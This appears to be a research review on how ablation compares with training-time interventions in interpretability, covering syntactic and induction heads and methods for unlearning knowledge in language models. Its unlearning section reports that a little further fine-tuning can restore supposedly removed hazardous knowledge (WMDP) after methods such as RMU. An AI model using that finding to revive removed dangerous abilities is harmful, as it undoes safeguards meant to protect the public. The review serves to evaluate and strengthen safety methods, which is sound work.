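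Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used a similar penalty on two-layer GPT-2 models, which predict the next word instead of masked ones. The stronger the penalty, the lower the BLiMP score, so the effect on grammar isn't limited to BERT. They also trained models with a penalty on copying repeated sequences, which could have served as a partial control, but they report grammar results only for the syntactic penalty.

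Aoyama and Wilcox were mainly interested in human reading times. People tend to take longer to read words to which a language model assigns low probability. As a model trains, its probabilities predict reading times better up to a point, after which the fit often gets worse. They found that this turning point usually comes at about the time specialised heads form, and used both ablation and training to investigate the connection.

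First they zeroed the attention weights of one head at a time in saved copies of five models. If the specialised heads were worsening the models' fit to human reading times, ablating them should have improved it more than ablating other heads. The results for syntactic heads pointed in opposite directions in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But when they penalised syntactic attention throughout training, the models usually fit reading times better.

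Aoyama and Wilcox suggest that forming these heads changes what a model learns afterwards, and that this later learning harms the fit. That would explain why switching off a head in the finished model doesn't undo the harm. However, the ablations removed one head at a time, while the penalty acted on all of them. Self-repair could hide the effect of removing a single head, so ablating the syntactic heads together would be a fairer comparison. Aoyama and Wilcox describe their results as somewhat inconclusive.

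### Whether explanations need training history

Naomi Saphra, one of Chen's co-authors, made the general argument in a 2023 essay for The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*. The title refers to methods that examine only a model's final state and ignore how it got there. She compares them to the old European belief that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was honoured to have a guest. People who didn't know how the cuckoo evolved found it hard to see that it was exploiting the host. Similarly, a researcher who finds a tidy structure in a finished network can easily invent a purpose for it, when it may be a remnant, a side effect or something that another feature once depended on. Saphra recommends repeating any analysis on several copies of the model saved during training. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she went further and said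 that without a model's origins "you don't understand why anything works".

A model's output depends only on its input and its current weights, so if two training runs ended with identical weights, every ablation would give identical results in both, however different their histories. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), there are various kinds of explanation, and mechanistic interpretability looks for the mechanisms by which a model works. On that view, someone who wants to know whether GPT-2 uses its subject-verb heads should experiment on GPT-2, as Timkey and Linzen did. Training history is essential for explaining why the heads are there and for determining whether a model could have learned grammar without them.

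Saphra concedes in her essay that researchers can establish simple claims from a finished model alone, such as which neurons respond to which properties. She also accepts that causal claims require interventions, even when they come from watching a model train. Her statement in Quanta is too strong if "why" includes how the finished model computes an answer.

A model's training history can still help researchers decide what to test. In the earlier example of a head that adds 3 and a component that subtracts 3, ablating both would show that the pair contributes nothing, and researchers could interpret that result without knowing anything about training. But a large network has too many pairs to test them all. If copies saved during training showed the head appearing first and the opposing component growing later, they would suggest which pair to ablate.

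## Induction heads and learning from examples in the prompt

Induction heads, which copy text from earlier in the prompt, form early in training, just when language models start making much better use of long prompts. Copies of a model saved during training can show that the heads and this ability appeared together, but not that the ability needed the heads. Researchers have tested whether it does both by ablating the heads in trained models and by training models in which few of them develop.

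An induction head works together with a head in an earlier layer. Suppose the text so far is "Mrs Dursley met Mrs", which a model might split into six tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Mrs | D | urs | ley | met | Mrs |
| Copy of the previous token | – | Mrs | D | urs | ley | met |

The earlier head, called a previous-token head, adds the copies in the bottom row to the residual stream. At position 6, the induction head compares the current token, "Mrs", with these copies. The match is at position 2, so the head attends there and raises the logit of "D", the token at that position, which makes "Dursley" a more likely continuation. The procedure works for any tokens, even random ones, but it normally takes two layers because the induction head needs the earlier head's output.

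Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined these heads by their behaviour on a random sequence that occurs twice. In the second copy, an induction head attends from each token to the one that followed it in the first copy (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). If the sequence has s tokens and A(p, q) is the attention weight from position p to position q, then

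prefix-matching score = average of A(s + i, i + 1) over i = 1, …, s − 1

A head that puts all its attention on the right token every time scores 1.

### Copying tasks and abstractive tasks

In-context learning is the ability to learn a task from the prompt without any change to the weights. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of task. In an extractive task, the answer is in the prompt. After "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", for example, the model should answer "pen", the first word of the new list. In an abstractive task, the model has to supply an answer that isn't in the prompt, such as "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:".

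Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning on ordinary text instead. With the sign chosen so that higher is better, their measure is

in-context learning score = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" scores in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The score therefore reflects anything that makes later tokens easier to predict, including repeated names as well as examples of a task. In models with more than one layer, it rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. One-layer models showed neither change. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the multi-layer models got better at predicting the repeated name "Dursleys" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. Induction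 heads would be expected to have both effects.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning in large models too. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found a head that met their definition on random text and also attended to the corresponding words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. They acknowledged another explanation for the timing. Models may learn at this point to combine layers in general, so that induction heads and other useful mechanisms appear together.

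### Ablating induction heads in trained models

Olsson and colleagues ablated heads one at a time in models with one to six layers. In the models without MLP blocks, almost all of the in-context learning score seemed to come from induction heads. They considered the evidence for small models with MLP blocks only suggestive, and they did not ablate heads in their larger models. They also warned that ablating single heads can hide the importance of heads that do similar work, a problem closely related to self-repair.

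They then changed the architecture to make induction easier to learn. A head decides how much to attend to a position by comparing the current token with a vector at that position, called its key. In the modified models, each head could mix the keys of neighbouring positions:

new key at position j = σ · (key at j) + (1 − σ) · (key at j − 1)

Each head learned a value of σ between 0 and 1 during training. The mixture gives a head information about the previous token without help from an earlier layer, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change showed the sudden improvement that ordinary one-layer models lack, and in two-layer models it came earlier than usual. This is better evidence than the timing alone. It shows that induction is enough to produce the improvement in these small models, but it doesn't rule out that larger models have other ways to achieve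 it.

For larger models, the main ablation evidence comes from Crosbie and Shutova's *Induction heads as an essential mechanism for pattern matching in in-context learning* (2025). According to the summary in Sabry and Belz's *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), removing a small fraction of the heads with the highest induction scores reduced the benefit of examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks, and also reduced it on language tasks. Calling the patterns "abstract" does not imply that the answers were missing from the prompt.

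Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which attention heads matter for in-context learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads. The output of a function-vector head represents the task the examples illustrate, such as naming a country's capital, and can trigger that task in later layers. As Şahin and colleagues report, Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for performing in-context tasks. They also found that Olsson and colleagues' score, which depends strongly on induction heads, poorly predicts how well a finished model performs such tasks.

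### Training without a reward for copying

None of these ablations shows whether a model could have learned abstractive tasks without induction heads. To test this, Şahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters from the same random starting weights, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. They trained one normally and the other with a method they call HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. HAPAX uses loss masking, as Rathi and Radford did with medical text, and leaves a token out of the loss if it and the token before it have already occurred together:

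leave out token x_t if (x_{t−1}, x_t) = (x_{i−1}, x_i) for some earlier position i

In "Mrs Dursley met Mrs Dursley", this leaves out the second "D", "urs" and "ley", but not the second "Mrs", because the pair "met Mrs" is new. HAPAX left out 31.7% of all tokens, so the model also had less to learn from. As a control, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model for 5,000 steps, leaving out the same number of tokens from each text, chosen at random.

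| Training, after 5,000 steps | Accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random tokens left out | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

The loss of copying therefore came from which tokens HAPAX left out, not how many. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 during training, most of them in a sudden jump. In the HAPAX model, only one did, and it developed gradually. The HAPAX model did worse on nearly all extractive tasks where the two models differed significantly. Its accuracy at choosing the first of three words was 19.1%, compared with 94.9% for the normal model.

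For abstractive tasks, Şahin and colleagues gave the models five examples per prompt. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so a model can often be right just by repeating an answer from the examples. They therefore ran a second test in which the correct answer did not appear in any of the examples.

| Abstractive tasks | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer kept out of the examples | HAPAX, answer kept out of the examples |
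|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation of single words (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

When the answer was kept out of the examples, accuracy also started to rise at about the same point in training for both models. Five examples gave better results than one on most tasks, so the models were not relying only on stored knowledge. The HAPAX model was much worse than the normal model at predicting ordinary text, but it learned abstractive tasks about as well, with far less copying and without the sudden formation of induction heads.

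The HAPAX model's higher score in the second test is weaker evidence than it looks. HAPAX includes a token in the loss only if it follows the previous token for the first time in that text, so copying an earlier continuation would always give the wrong answer there. Training therefore penalises copying as well as not rewarding it. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model, six lowered the logit of the correct token when a random sequence was repeated, compared with two in the normal model. A model that avoids repetition has an advantage when every answer in the examples is wrong. In a sentiment task, keeping the correct answer out of the examples reduced the normal model's accuracy from 64.6% to 2.7%, but raised the HAPAX model's from 17.4% to 36.8%.

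The word-form and translation tasks allow a fairer comparison, because keeping the answer out of the prompt made almost no difference to either model. The HAPAX model did better on both kinds of task. For example, it scored 78.2% at putting verbs into the past tense, while the other model scored 55.3%. But neither model translated well, so the translation results provide little evidence about what happens once a model has learned to translate.

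### How far the HAPAX result reaches

The main comparison uses one seed. Two further pairs of models, trained with other seeds, different hardware and a different numerical format, showed the same pattern. In the normal models, eight and nine heads passed the 0.8 mark, compared with one and two in the HAPAX models. In a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models, the HAPAX model scored 25.2% on abstractive tasks and the normal model 23.0%. These runs make it unlikely that the result is due to one particular seed, but all the models are small, and the tasks are short, with a few examples.

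HAPAX also reduces copying but does not eliminate it. By the end of training, accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% below the normal model's. A stricter version, which treats tokens with similar input vectors as the same, brought it to 89% below. But the stricter model scored lower than the normal model on abstractive tasks, with 10.9% overall and 12.8% when the answer was kept out of the examples. Şahin and colleagues point out that this version left out 52.5% of all tokens and may have removed useful material unrelated to copying. Alternatively, abstractive tasks may need some of the looser matching that it suppresses. A control model with 52.5% of its tokens left out at random would help distinguish these explanations.

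Some prefix matching may be present before any training. Şahin and colleagues took the output of layer 4 from the normal model at step 5,000, when that layer contained a previous-token head, and patched it into the same model at its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score in the later, untrained layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of normal training. Previous-token heads have other uses, such as combining word pieces, so removing the reward for copying does not remove everything that induction heads depend on.

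### Why suppressing the heads directly failed

Before using HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads directly. They added the prefix-matching score to the loss, much as Chen and colleagues had penalised syntactic attention in BERT. When they computed the penalty on random sequences, the pattern was absent on those sequences but remained on natural text. When they computed it on the training text, the scores fell everywhere, yet the model still learned to copy. Its heads attended to a neighbouring position and got the token from there.

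They also trained a model with 160 million parameters and, whenever one of its heads scored above 0.3 on prefix matching, replaced that head's weights with new random ones. The model ended up with three times as many induction heads as a normally trained one. When they also reset the optimiser's stored information about those heads, training stalled.

In each case, copying still lowered the loss on the training text, so training restored the heads or produced another way to copy. HAPAX worked better because it changed what the loss rewards. The suppressed BERT models may have used something like the neighbouring-position trick, getting some grammatical information through nearby words. This could be one reason they still learned part of the grammar.

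Sabry and Belz tried to strengthen induction heads instead. They trained models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters on natural text mixed with sequences of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. They inserted a sequence before half of the natural texts at first and gradually reduced that share to zero. For comparison, they trained models on natural text alone with the same compute budget. The inserted sequences made induction heads more active but did not consistently improve how well the models learned from examples in the prompt. Scores were nearly equal on standard benchmarks, and the largest model did best on a set of simple function tasks when trained on natural text alone.

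Sabry and Belz then ablated the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores, presumably one head per layer, since the models have 12 to 24 heads in each. This did more damage than ablating random heads. The relative drop was largest in the models trained only on natural text, although the other models had more induction activity. A high prefix-matching score therefore doesn't show how much a model relies on a head. Sabry and Belz conclude that the additional copying sequences spread induction over more heads, which made each one easier to replace.

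### Which claims conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from measuring in-context learning in two ways. The two teams' results agree on Olsson and colleagues' score, which rises suddenly during normal training but gets worse as the HAPAX model trains. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the score only from tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden rise in the normal model disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly. Olsson and colleagues' ablations remain good evidence that induction heads produce most of this score in small models without MLP blocks, but the score hardly measures abstractive learning.

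Crosbie and Shutova's result is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's, since induction heads can matter a great deal even if function-vector heads matter more. HAPAX doesn't contradict either result, because a component can be necessary at inference but not for learning, as in Example A. For example, when Şahin and colleagues ablated the two strongest previous-token heads in their own models, the normal model's accuracy fell close to zero, but the HAPAX model's fell less. Normal training had made the model more dependent on these heads than it had to be.

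The evidence does conflict on how abstractive learning develops. If a model had to form induction heads suddenly before it could learn abstractive tasks, the HAPAX model should have failed at them or learned them much later. It did neither, which is strong evidence against this requirement for the tasks tested. Yin and Steinhardt found that heads with high prefix-matching scores often turn into other heads involved in in-context learning, which suggests a weaker claim, that function-vector heads develop out of induction heads. Function-vector heads also formed under HAPAX, and ablating them reduced abstractive performance more than ablating the prefix-matching heads did. They evidently don't require many strong induction heads, though they could still develop from a few weak ones.

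Olsson and colleagues' broader hypothesis about looser matching in large models is still open. Ordinary HAPAX targets exact repetition, and although the stricter version reduced abstractive performance, it is not yet clear why.

### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

Researchers can also supply all or part of a mechanism during training and observe what the model still has to learn. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, call this clamping. At every training step, they set certain activations to values they choose, while gradient descent updates the weights.

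The networks had two attention layers and no MLP blocks. Each prompt showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the network had to give its label. The labels changed at random from prompt to prompt, so memorising them did not help. At first, accuracy stayed at about 50% while the networks guessed between the two labels in the prompt. It then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer.

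Singh and colleagues first tested whether the network needed all eight heads in that layer. Ablating the strongest one after training left accuracy at about 98%, and ablating any other had almost no effect. They then trained eight versions of the network, each with a different head as the only active one in that layer. Every version learned the task, but more slowly than the full network, so the additional heads sped up learning but were not necessary for learning the task or performing it.

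To explain the sudden rise, Singh and colleagues used a model in which several parts multiply together. In a simplified version with three numbers and a target of 1, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and gradient flow gives

da/dτ = bc · (1 − abc)

As in Example B, factors that all start close to zero barely change at first, so the loss stays on a plateau before it drops. If a researcher clamps b and c at 1, the equation becomes da/dτ = 1 − a, and a approaches its target exponentially from the start. If only c is clamped, a and b each change slowly while the other is near zero, so the plateau remains. A smooth curve after clamping therefore suggests that only one part was left to learn, while a plateau suggests at least two.

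Singh and colleagues applied this reasoning to a network with one induction head:

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token information | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token information and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
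| Previous-token information and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential decline |
| Previous-token information and copying | Matching | Nearly exponential decline |

They concluded that the sudden rise in accuracy comes mainly from three parts that have to develop together: carrying each token forward to the next position, matching the current token, and copying the label to the output. Earlier work had mostly neglected copying. Clamping also showed why training took longer on some data. More distinct characters slowed matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching.

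Ablation could not have separated these delays, because induction fails in the finished network if any of the three parts is completely missing, however hard that part was to learn. The clamping results are convincing for this small network, but nobody knows whether the same three parts determine when induction heads form in a language model trained on ordinary text.

### Components whose effect reverses during training

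An ablation can also give opposite results at different stages of training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the Pythia models on sentences about Mary and John in which "John" occurs twice and "Mary" is the right answer. For a period early in training, the models favor the repeated name, "John". The 160-million-parameter model chose correctly only 31.7% of the time at step 2,000, although its loss on ordinary text kept falling.

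Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John", in layers 3 to 5, with its value from a prompt that had a third name in that position. They also tried replacing it with a random vector of the same length. The table shows the correct name's logit minus the incorrect name's.

| 160-million-parameter model | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in the unchanged model | −0.753 | 3.790 |
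| Effect of patching in a state from the other prompt | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Effect of patching in a random vector | +0.920 | −4.126 |

The same replacement helped the early model and harmed the finished one. A random vector worked just as well, so the cause must be the loss of the original state rather than anything the other prompt contributed. Replacing the state at the other tested positions also had large effects, but none of those effects changed sign.

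At step 2,000, a group of attention heads was copying the repeated name to the output. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name raised the correct name's lead by 0.804. Another head, which strongly suppresses the repeated name at the end of training, was almost inactive and gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention. By step 3,000, it gave that token 85%. When Dahiya and Blondin put this head's final weights into the model from step 2,000, the lead rose from −0.753 to 0.849, about 35% of the way to its final value, so the head explains a good part of the recovery.

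They found similar reversals in other model families. In two independently trained GPT-2 models, replacing the output of the first MLP block with its output on a prompt without repetition increased the lead by 1.123 and 1.472 early in training, but reduced it by 4.081 and 4.607 at the end.

Neither result shows that a single attention head reversed its function. The residual stream at the second "John" contains contributions from many components, and the effect of the first MLP block depends on every layer after it. The same information about repetition could first lead to copying and later, once the suppressing head has developed, help the model avoid the repeated name. An ablation at step 2,000 would correctly show that the state at the second "John" is harmful to that model, but anyone who used this result to choose what to remove from the finished model would remove something it depends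 on.

Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying develops before suppression. The suppressing head may be useful only once the model has started copying, or the order may come from the training text. They suggest changing how copying develops during training and measuring whether suppression changes with it. HAPAX would be only a partial test, because it discourages copying the continuation of an earlier phrase but keeps single repeated names in the loss.

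## Knowledge removed by fine-tuning and knowledge never learned

Dahiya and Blondin's replacements lasted for one run, so the Pythia models kept everything they had learned. Unlearning is supposed to be permanent. A company may have to delete someone's personal data, or may want to release a model without a dangerous skill, and it can't afford to retrain the model every time. Instead, it fine-tunes the model until the model stops giving the answers. The model may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it but not use it. The best way to find out which is to compare it with a model that never had the knowledge.

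### The never-trained reference

The comparison involves three models: the original; the unlearned model, which starts from the original's weights; and the reference, which is trained from random weights without the forget set. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, count unlearning as successful if the unlearned model behaves like the reference on questions about the forget set. A stricter standard also compares how the two models respond to further training, since models with very different weights can give the same answers.

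The aim determines what to leave out of the reference model's training data. If the forget set is one newspaper's coverage of an election, a model trained without it would still learn who won from other newspapers. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) adopts a distinction between "untraining", which removes the influence of particular examples, and unlearning, which removes a concept or ability wherever it came from. The right reference for untraining is a model trained without only that newspaper's coverage, while unlearning needs one trained without any text that reveals the result, which is much harder to arrange.

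Large models rarely have a reference of either kind. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) conclude that there is "no true oracle" for what a model knows, because training a model without the concept costs too much. As a substitute, they used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. No model can have learned about these authors from ordinary text, and none of the ten models they tested answered any of the questions correctly. This guarantees ignorance, but of a different subject, so it doesn't show how a model that had never read about Harry Potter would process a question about him.

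TOFU also lets researchers produce, with little computation, a comparison model that never learned the removed knowledge. They first fine-tune a model on information about fictitious authors, then have it unlearn some of them. To get the comparison model, they only need to repeat the fine-tuning without those authors. However, knowledge added by fine-tuning may differ from knowledge acquired in the original training.

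### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

The simplest unlearning objective reverses ordinary training. If g is the gradient of the loss on the forget set and η is the step size, gradient ascent updates the weights by

θ_new = θ + η · g

Each step of gradient ascent makes the forget examples less probable. The loss on an answer is −log p, which grows without limit as the answer's probability p approaches zero, so there is no maximum at which training would stop. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) used gradient ascent to make a generator of handwritten digits forget the digit 1. The generator stopped producing 1s, but it also stopped producing recognisable images of any kind. A standard measure of image quality, on which lower is better, rose from 20.7 to 612.3.

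Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, limits the damage. Let r be the answer's probability in the current model divided by its probability in the original. Then

NPO loss = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a constant. Its gradient points in the same direction as gradient ascent but has the weight

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r and w are both 1. With β = 0.1, the value Ataee and Triantafillou used, w has fallen to 0.18 by the time the answer is ten billion times less probable than before. A long answer can become that improbable through a moderate drop in the probability of each token, because its probability is the product over all its tokens. As w falls, NPO pushes the answer's probability down less strongly, while gradient ascent keeps pushing.

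Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, works on the activations h at a chosen layer:

RMU loss = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push the activations along u, and h₀ is the original model's activation. The first term scrambles the layer's activations on the forget topic, and the second keeps them as they were on everything else. Ataee and Triantafillou set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200.

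NPO only requires the answer to become unlikely, and the first term of RMU's loss only requires one layer's activations to move away from their original values. Training can satisfy that term without changing any later layer. The later layers may still be able to turn the original activations into the right answer, but they no longer receive those activations.

### How the answer disappears

Gradient descent can lower the probability of the forbidden answer by weakening the weights that contribute to it or by changing other weights to counteract them. If the contributing weights also help produce answers in the retain set, the second term of the objective penalizes weakening them, so it is easier to change the other weights.

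In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) had the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 unlearn facts about celebrities and measured how each neuron's influence on the answer changed. They calculated this influence by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. A positive result means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative one means that it opposes it. If unlearning had erased the facts, the positive influences should have shrunk. In most of the unlearned models, negative influence grew considerably more than positive influence shrank.

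This score is calculated from gradients, not by switching the neurons off, so by itself it is weak evidence that the opposing neurons stopped the model from giving the facts. Yang and colleagues also intervened during training, adding a penalty on the growth of negative influence to Gradient Difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. Accuracy on the forgotten facts fell to zero both with and without the penalty. The researchers then retrained the models on a tenth of those facts and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose to 48.13% without the penalty and 14.81% with it, compared with 68.42% for plain gradient ascent, 52.63% for RMU and 18.33% for NPO. The low figures are hard to interpret because the researchers normally stop unlearning at 33% accuracy, about what random answers would give. But 68.42% is well above that, and it was measured on facts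 not used for retraining.

Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning can also act on the wrong part of an answer. In TOFU, the answer to a question about an author's name is a sentence that repeats the birthplace and birth date from the question and ends with the name, for example Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Only the last few words are secret. The rest is a template that recurs in other answers of this type. Yoon and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn ten authors and computed

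loss ratio = (average loss on template words) / (average loss on the name)

The ratio rose steadily, so the model was losing the sentence pattern faster than the name. A ratio near 1 would have meant that unlearning suppressed both equally. The forget set repeats the pattern many times but each name only in the answers about one author, so the gradients for the pattern add up.

Further training can then bring the name back by restoring the pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned the unlearned models on the same type of question about *other* authors, the forgotten names reappeared. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a small amount of this training was enough. Training on different questions about the forgotten authors did not bring the names back, even though those texts contained them. When Yoon and colleagues rephrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the loss ratio settled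 near 1 and the names did not return after 50 steps of unlearning. The model also kept more of the knowledge it was meant to keep, averaging 0.31 instead of 0.16 on the retain set.

### Why fast relearning is ambiguous

Many researchers use a relearning test, which measures how quickly a forgotten ability returns with a little further training. Example B shows why a fast return doesn't imply that the knowledge never left, though it is often interpreted that way. The model computes u·v·x, with t at 0, and the target is 2x. Here v stands for stored knowledge and u for the route that carries it to the output. The last column gives the training time each model needs to get halfway to the target.

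| Model | u | v | Output | Time to halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2x | – |
| Unlearned by closing the route | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Never trained, no related knowledge | 0.001 | 0.001 | about 0 | 3.6 |
| Never trained on this task, but v learned from other data | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Unlearned past zero | −1 | 1.41 | −1.41x | 0.83 |

The unlearned model with u = 0 relearns the task twelve times as fast as a model that starts from almost nothing. But the model in the fourth row learns it just as fast without ever having been trained on it. That model acquired v from related material, just as training on a lot of general biology helps a model learn a specialised topic sooner. An experimenter who knows only that the unlearned model took 0.30 units can't tell whether the ability survived or whether any model with the same related training would have learned it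 at that speed. The reference provides a time for comparison, provided that its training included the same related material.

Slow relearning is ambiguous too. In the last row, unlearning has pushed the output past zero to the wrong side, so the model takes longer to relearn than the reference with the same background, even though the stored v is intact.

A different design makes the reference almost unnecessary. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) had models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts and tested them on the rest. They chose facts that could not be worked out from one another, so a model that had never known the rest could only guess. Retraining recovered 88% of the models' accuracy from before unlearning. Recovery was weaker for information learned in a separate round of fine-tuning than for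 information from pretraining, so tests that use facts added by fine-tuning may overstate how durable unlearning is.

The same reasoning applies to Yang and colleagues' test with a tenth of the facts and to the names that Yoon and colleagues recovered. A model that had never been trained on the name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti would not produce it after training on text about an author from Taipei. This is better evidence of retention than any number of training steps, because the recovered facts and names were not in the retraining data.

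### Recovery in a large model

Ataee and Triantafillou compared twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The forget set was WMDP, multiple-choice questions that researchers use as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They gave eleven of the unlearned models the same small amount of further training on text from the forget topics and measured how much accuracy returned.

| Effect of unlearning | Models | Accuracy regained |
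|---|---|---|
| Hardly any change | 3 | −0.002 to 0.006 |
| Lower accuracy on the forget questions, general text little affected | 5, including RMU and NPO | 0.059 to 0.302 |
| General damage | 3, including gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.012 |

After RMU, the model regained 0.274 in accuracy, and after a variant called Adaptive-RMU it regained 0.302. Gradient ascent had cut accuracy by 55%, to about 0.25, the score expected from guessing, so the original model must have scored around 0.56. RMU had cut accuracy by 48%, to about 0.29, so by this rough calculation the gain of 0.274 restored nearly all the accuracy lost.

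The other two groups show that a low recovery score does not prove erasure. Models that had hardly changed had nothing to regain, and models that gradient ascent had ruined could not learn much of anything in such a short time. One of the paper's more general results is a correlation of 0.65 between recovery and how much unlearning had changed the model's sensitivity to its weights on the forget text. Part of that correlation comes from models that neither changed nor forgot, which weakens the result.

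The retraining texts came from the forget topics themselves, so some of the 0.274 could be new learning. Retention probably explains most of it, since the score came back almost to where it had started after so little training. But no version of Llama-3.1-8B was trained without this material, so the experiment cannot show how much a model with the same background and no such knowledge would have gained.

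### A planted secret and a probe

Small models allow tighter experimental control. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a four-layer transformer with about 810,000 parameters until it completed one planted sentence with probability 1.000. They traced this behaviour to one of the network's 32 attention heads and edited only that head, which lowered the probability to 0.00013. One step of training on the planted sentence raised the probability above 0.90 again. A probe trained to distinguish the activations on the planted sentence from those on a control text was right every time before and after the edit.

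Neither figure is conclusive. The paper lists two steps for the unedited model even though it could already recite the secret, so a difference of a step or so means little. The direct relearning test also did not include a model that had never learned the secret for comparison. According to the paper, the probe reads 1.000 by construction when there is only one memorised sentence, because almost any classifier can separate one sentence from another.

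A second test added an untrained network and used background text without the secret. Over fifty steps, the probability of the secret stayed below 0.0026 in the edited model and below 0.016 in the untrained one. By that measure, the edited model was no more likely to produce the secret than a network that had never seen it.

A version with nine secrets gives the probe a fairer task. The probe trains on eight memorised sequences and their controls and must then classify the ninth pair, so it has to rely on something that memorised sequences have in common. Rupa and Andy also trained a second, clean network on the same openings but with a new random continuation each time, which left it nothing to memorise. They then fine-tuned the memorising network to imitate the clean one. The fine-tuned network's probability of completing the least certain secret fell from 0.98 to 0.000026, close to the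 clean network's 0.0000072. The probe still classified sequences in the fine-tuned network with 92.2% accuracy, but never exceeded 66.1% in the clean network.

The imitator therefore matched the reference in its answers but not in its activations. This doesn't settle whether it still contained the secrets, and an ablation in the same paper gives reason for caution. Rupa and Andy ablated the direction that the probe reads in the residual stream at one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model that has memorised several software licences. The probe's advantage over a control fell from 0.643 to 0.161 at that layer, but the model still recited the licences, with each token at most about 11% less probable. The signal that the probe detects is largely separate from the mechanism that produces the text, so finding the signal after unlearning doesn't show that the mechanism survived.

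Deeb and Roger give one reason not to assume that findings about planted facts apply to knowledge from pretraining. Another is that planted secrets may be a poor model of ordinary memories. Rupa and Andy trained a probe on texts that Pythia-70M had memorised in its original training, and in nearly every layer the probe performed at chance level when classifying a secret planted by fine-tuning.

### Recovery compared with a retrained model

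Mandal and Gottwald are among the few who divided recovery by that of a real reference. They worked with two small image generators. One, with 0.6 million parameters, had to forget the handwritten digit 1. The other, with 8.7 million, had to forget male faces. For each they trained a reference from scratch on the retain set alone. They then gave every model 50 steps of training on 20 forgotten images and computed

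relative recovery = (change in the share of forgotten images) / (the same change in the reference)

A value of 1 means the unlearned model learns the class as fast as the reference does. The paper's method, UNO, trains on the retain set and adds a penalty unless the gradients on the retain set and the forget set are at right angles. UNO-S alternates this with gradient surgery, which removes the part of each training step that lies along the forget gradient.

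| Method | Digit 1 | Male faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | Model collapsed |
| Gradient surgery | 0.288 | 1.329 |
| UNO | 0.270 | 1.357 |
| UNO-S | 0.288 | 1.529 |
| Reference | 1 | 1 |

Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the digit was truly unlearned and that the faces were still encoded in the weights. The second conclusion is reasonable because the reference model had also learned about faces from the retain set, so general familiarity with faces can't explain why the unlearned models were faster.

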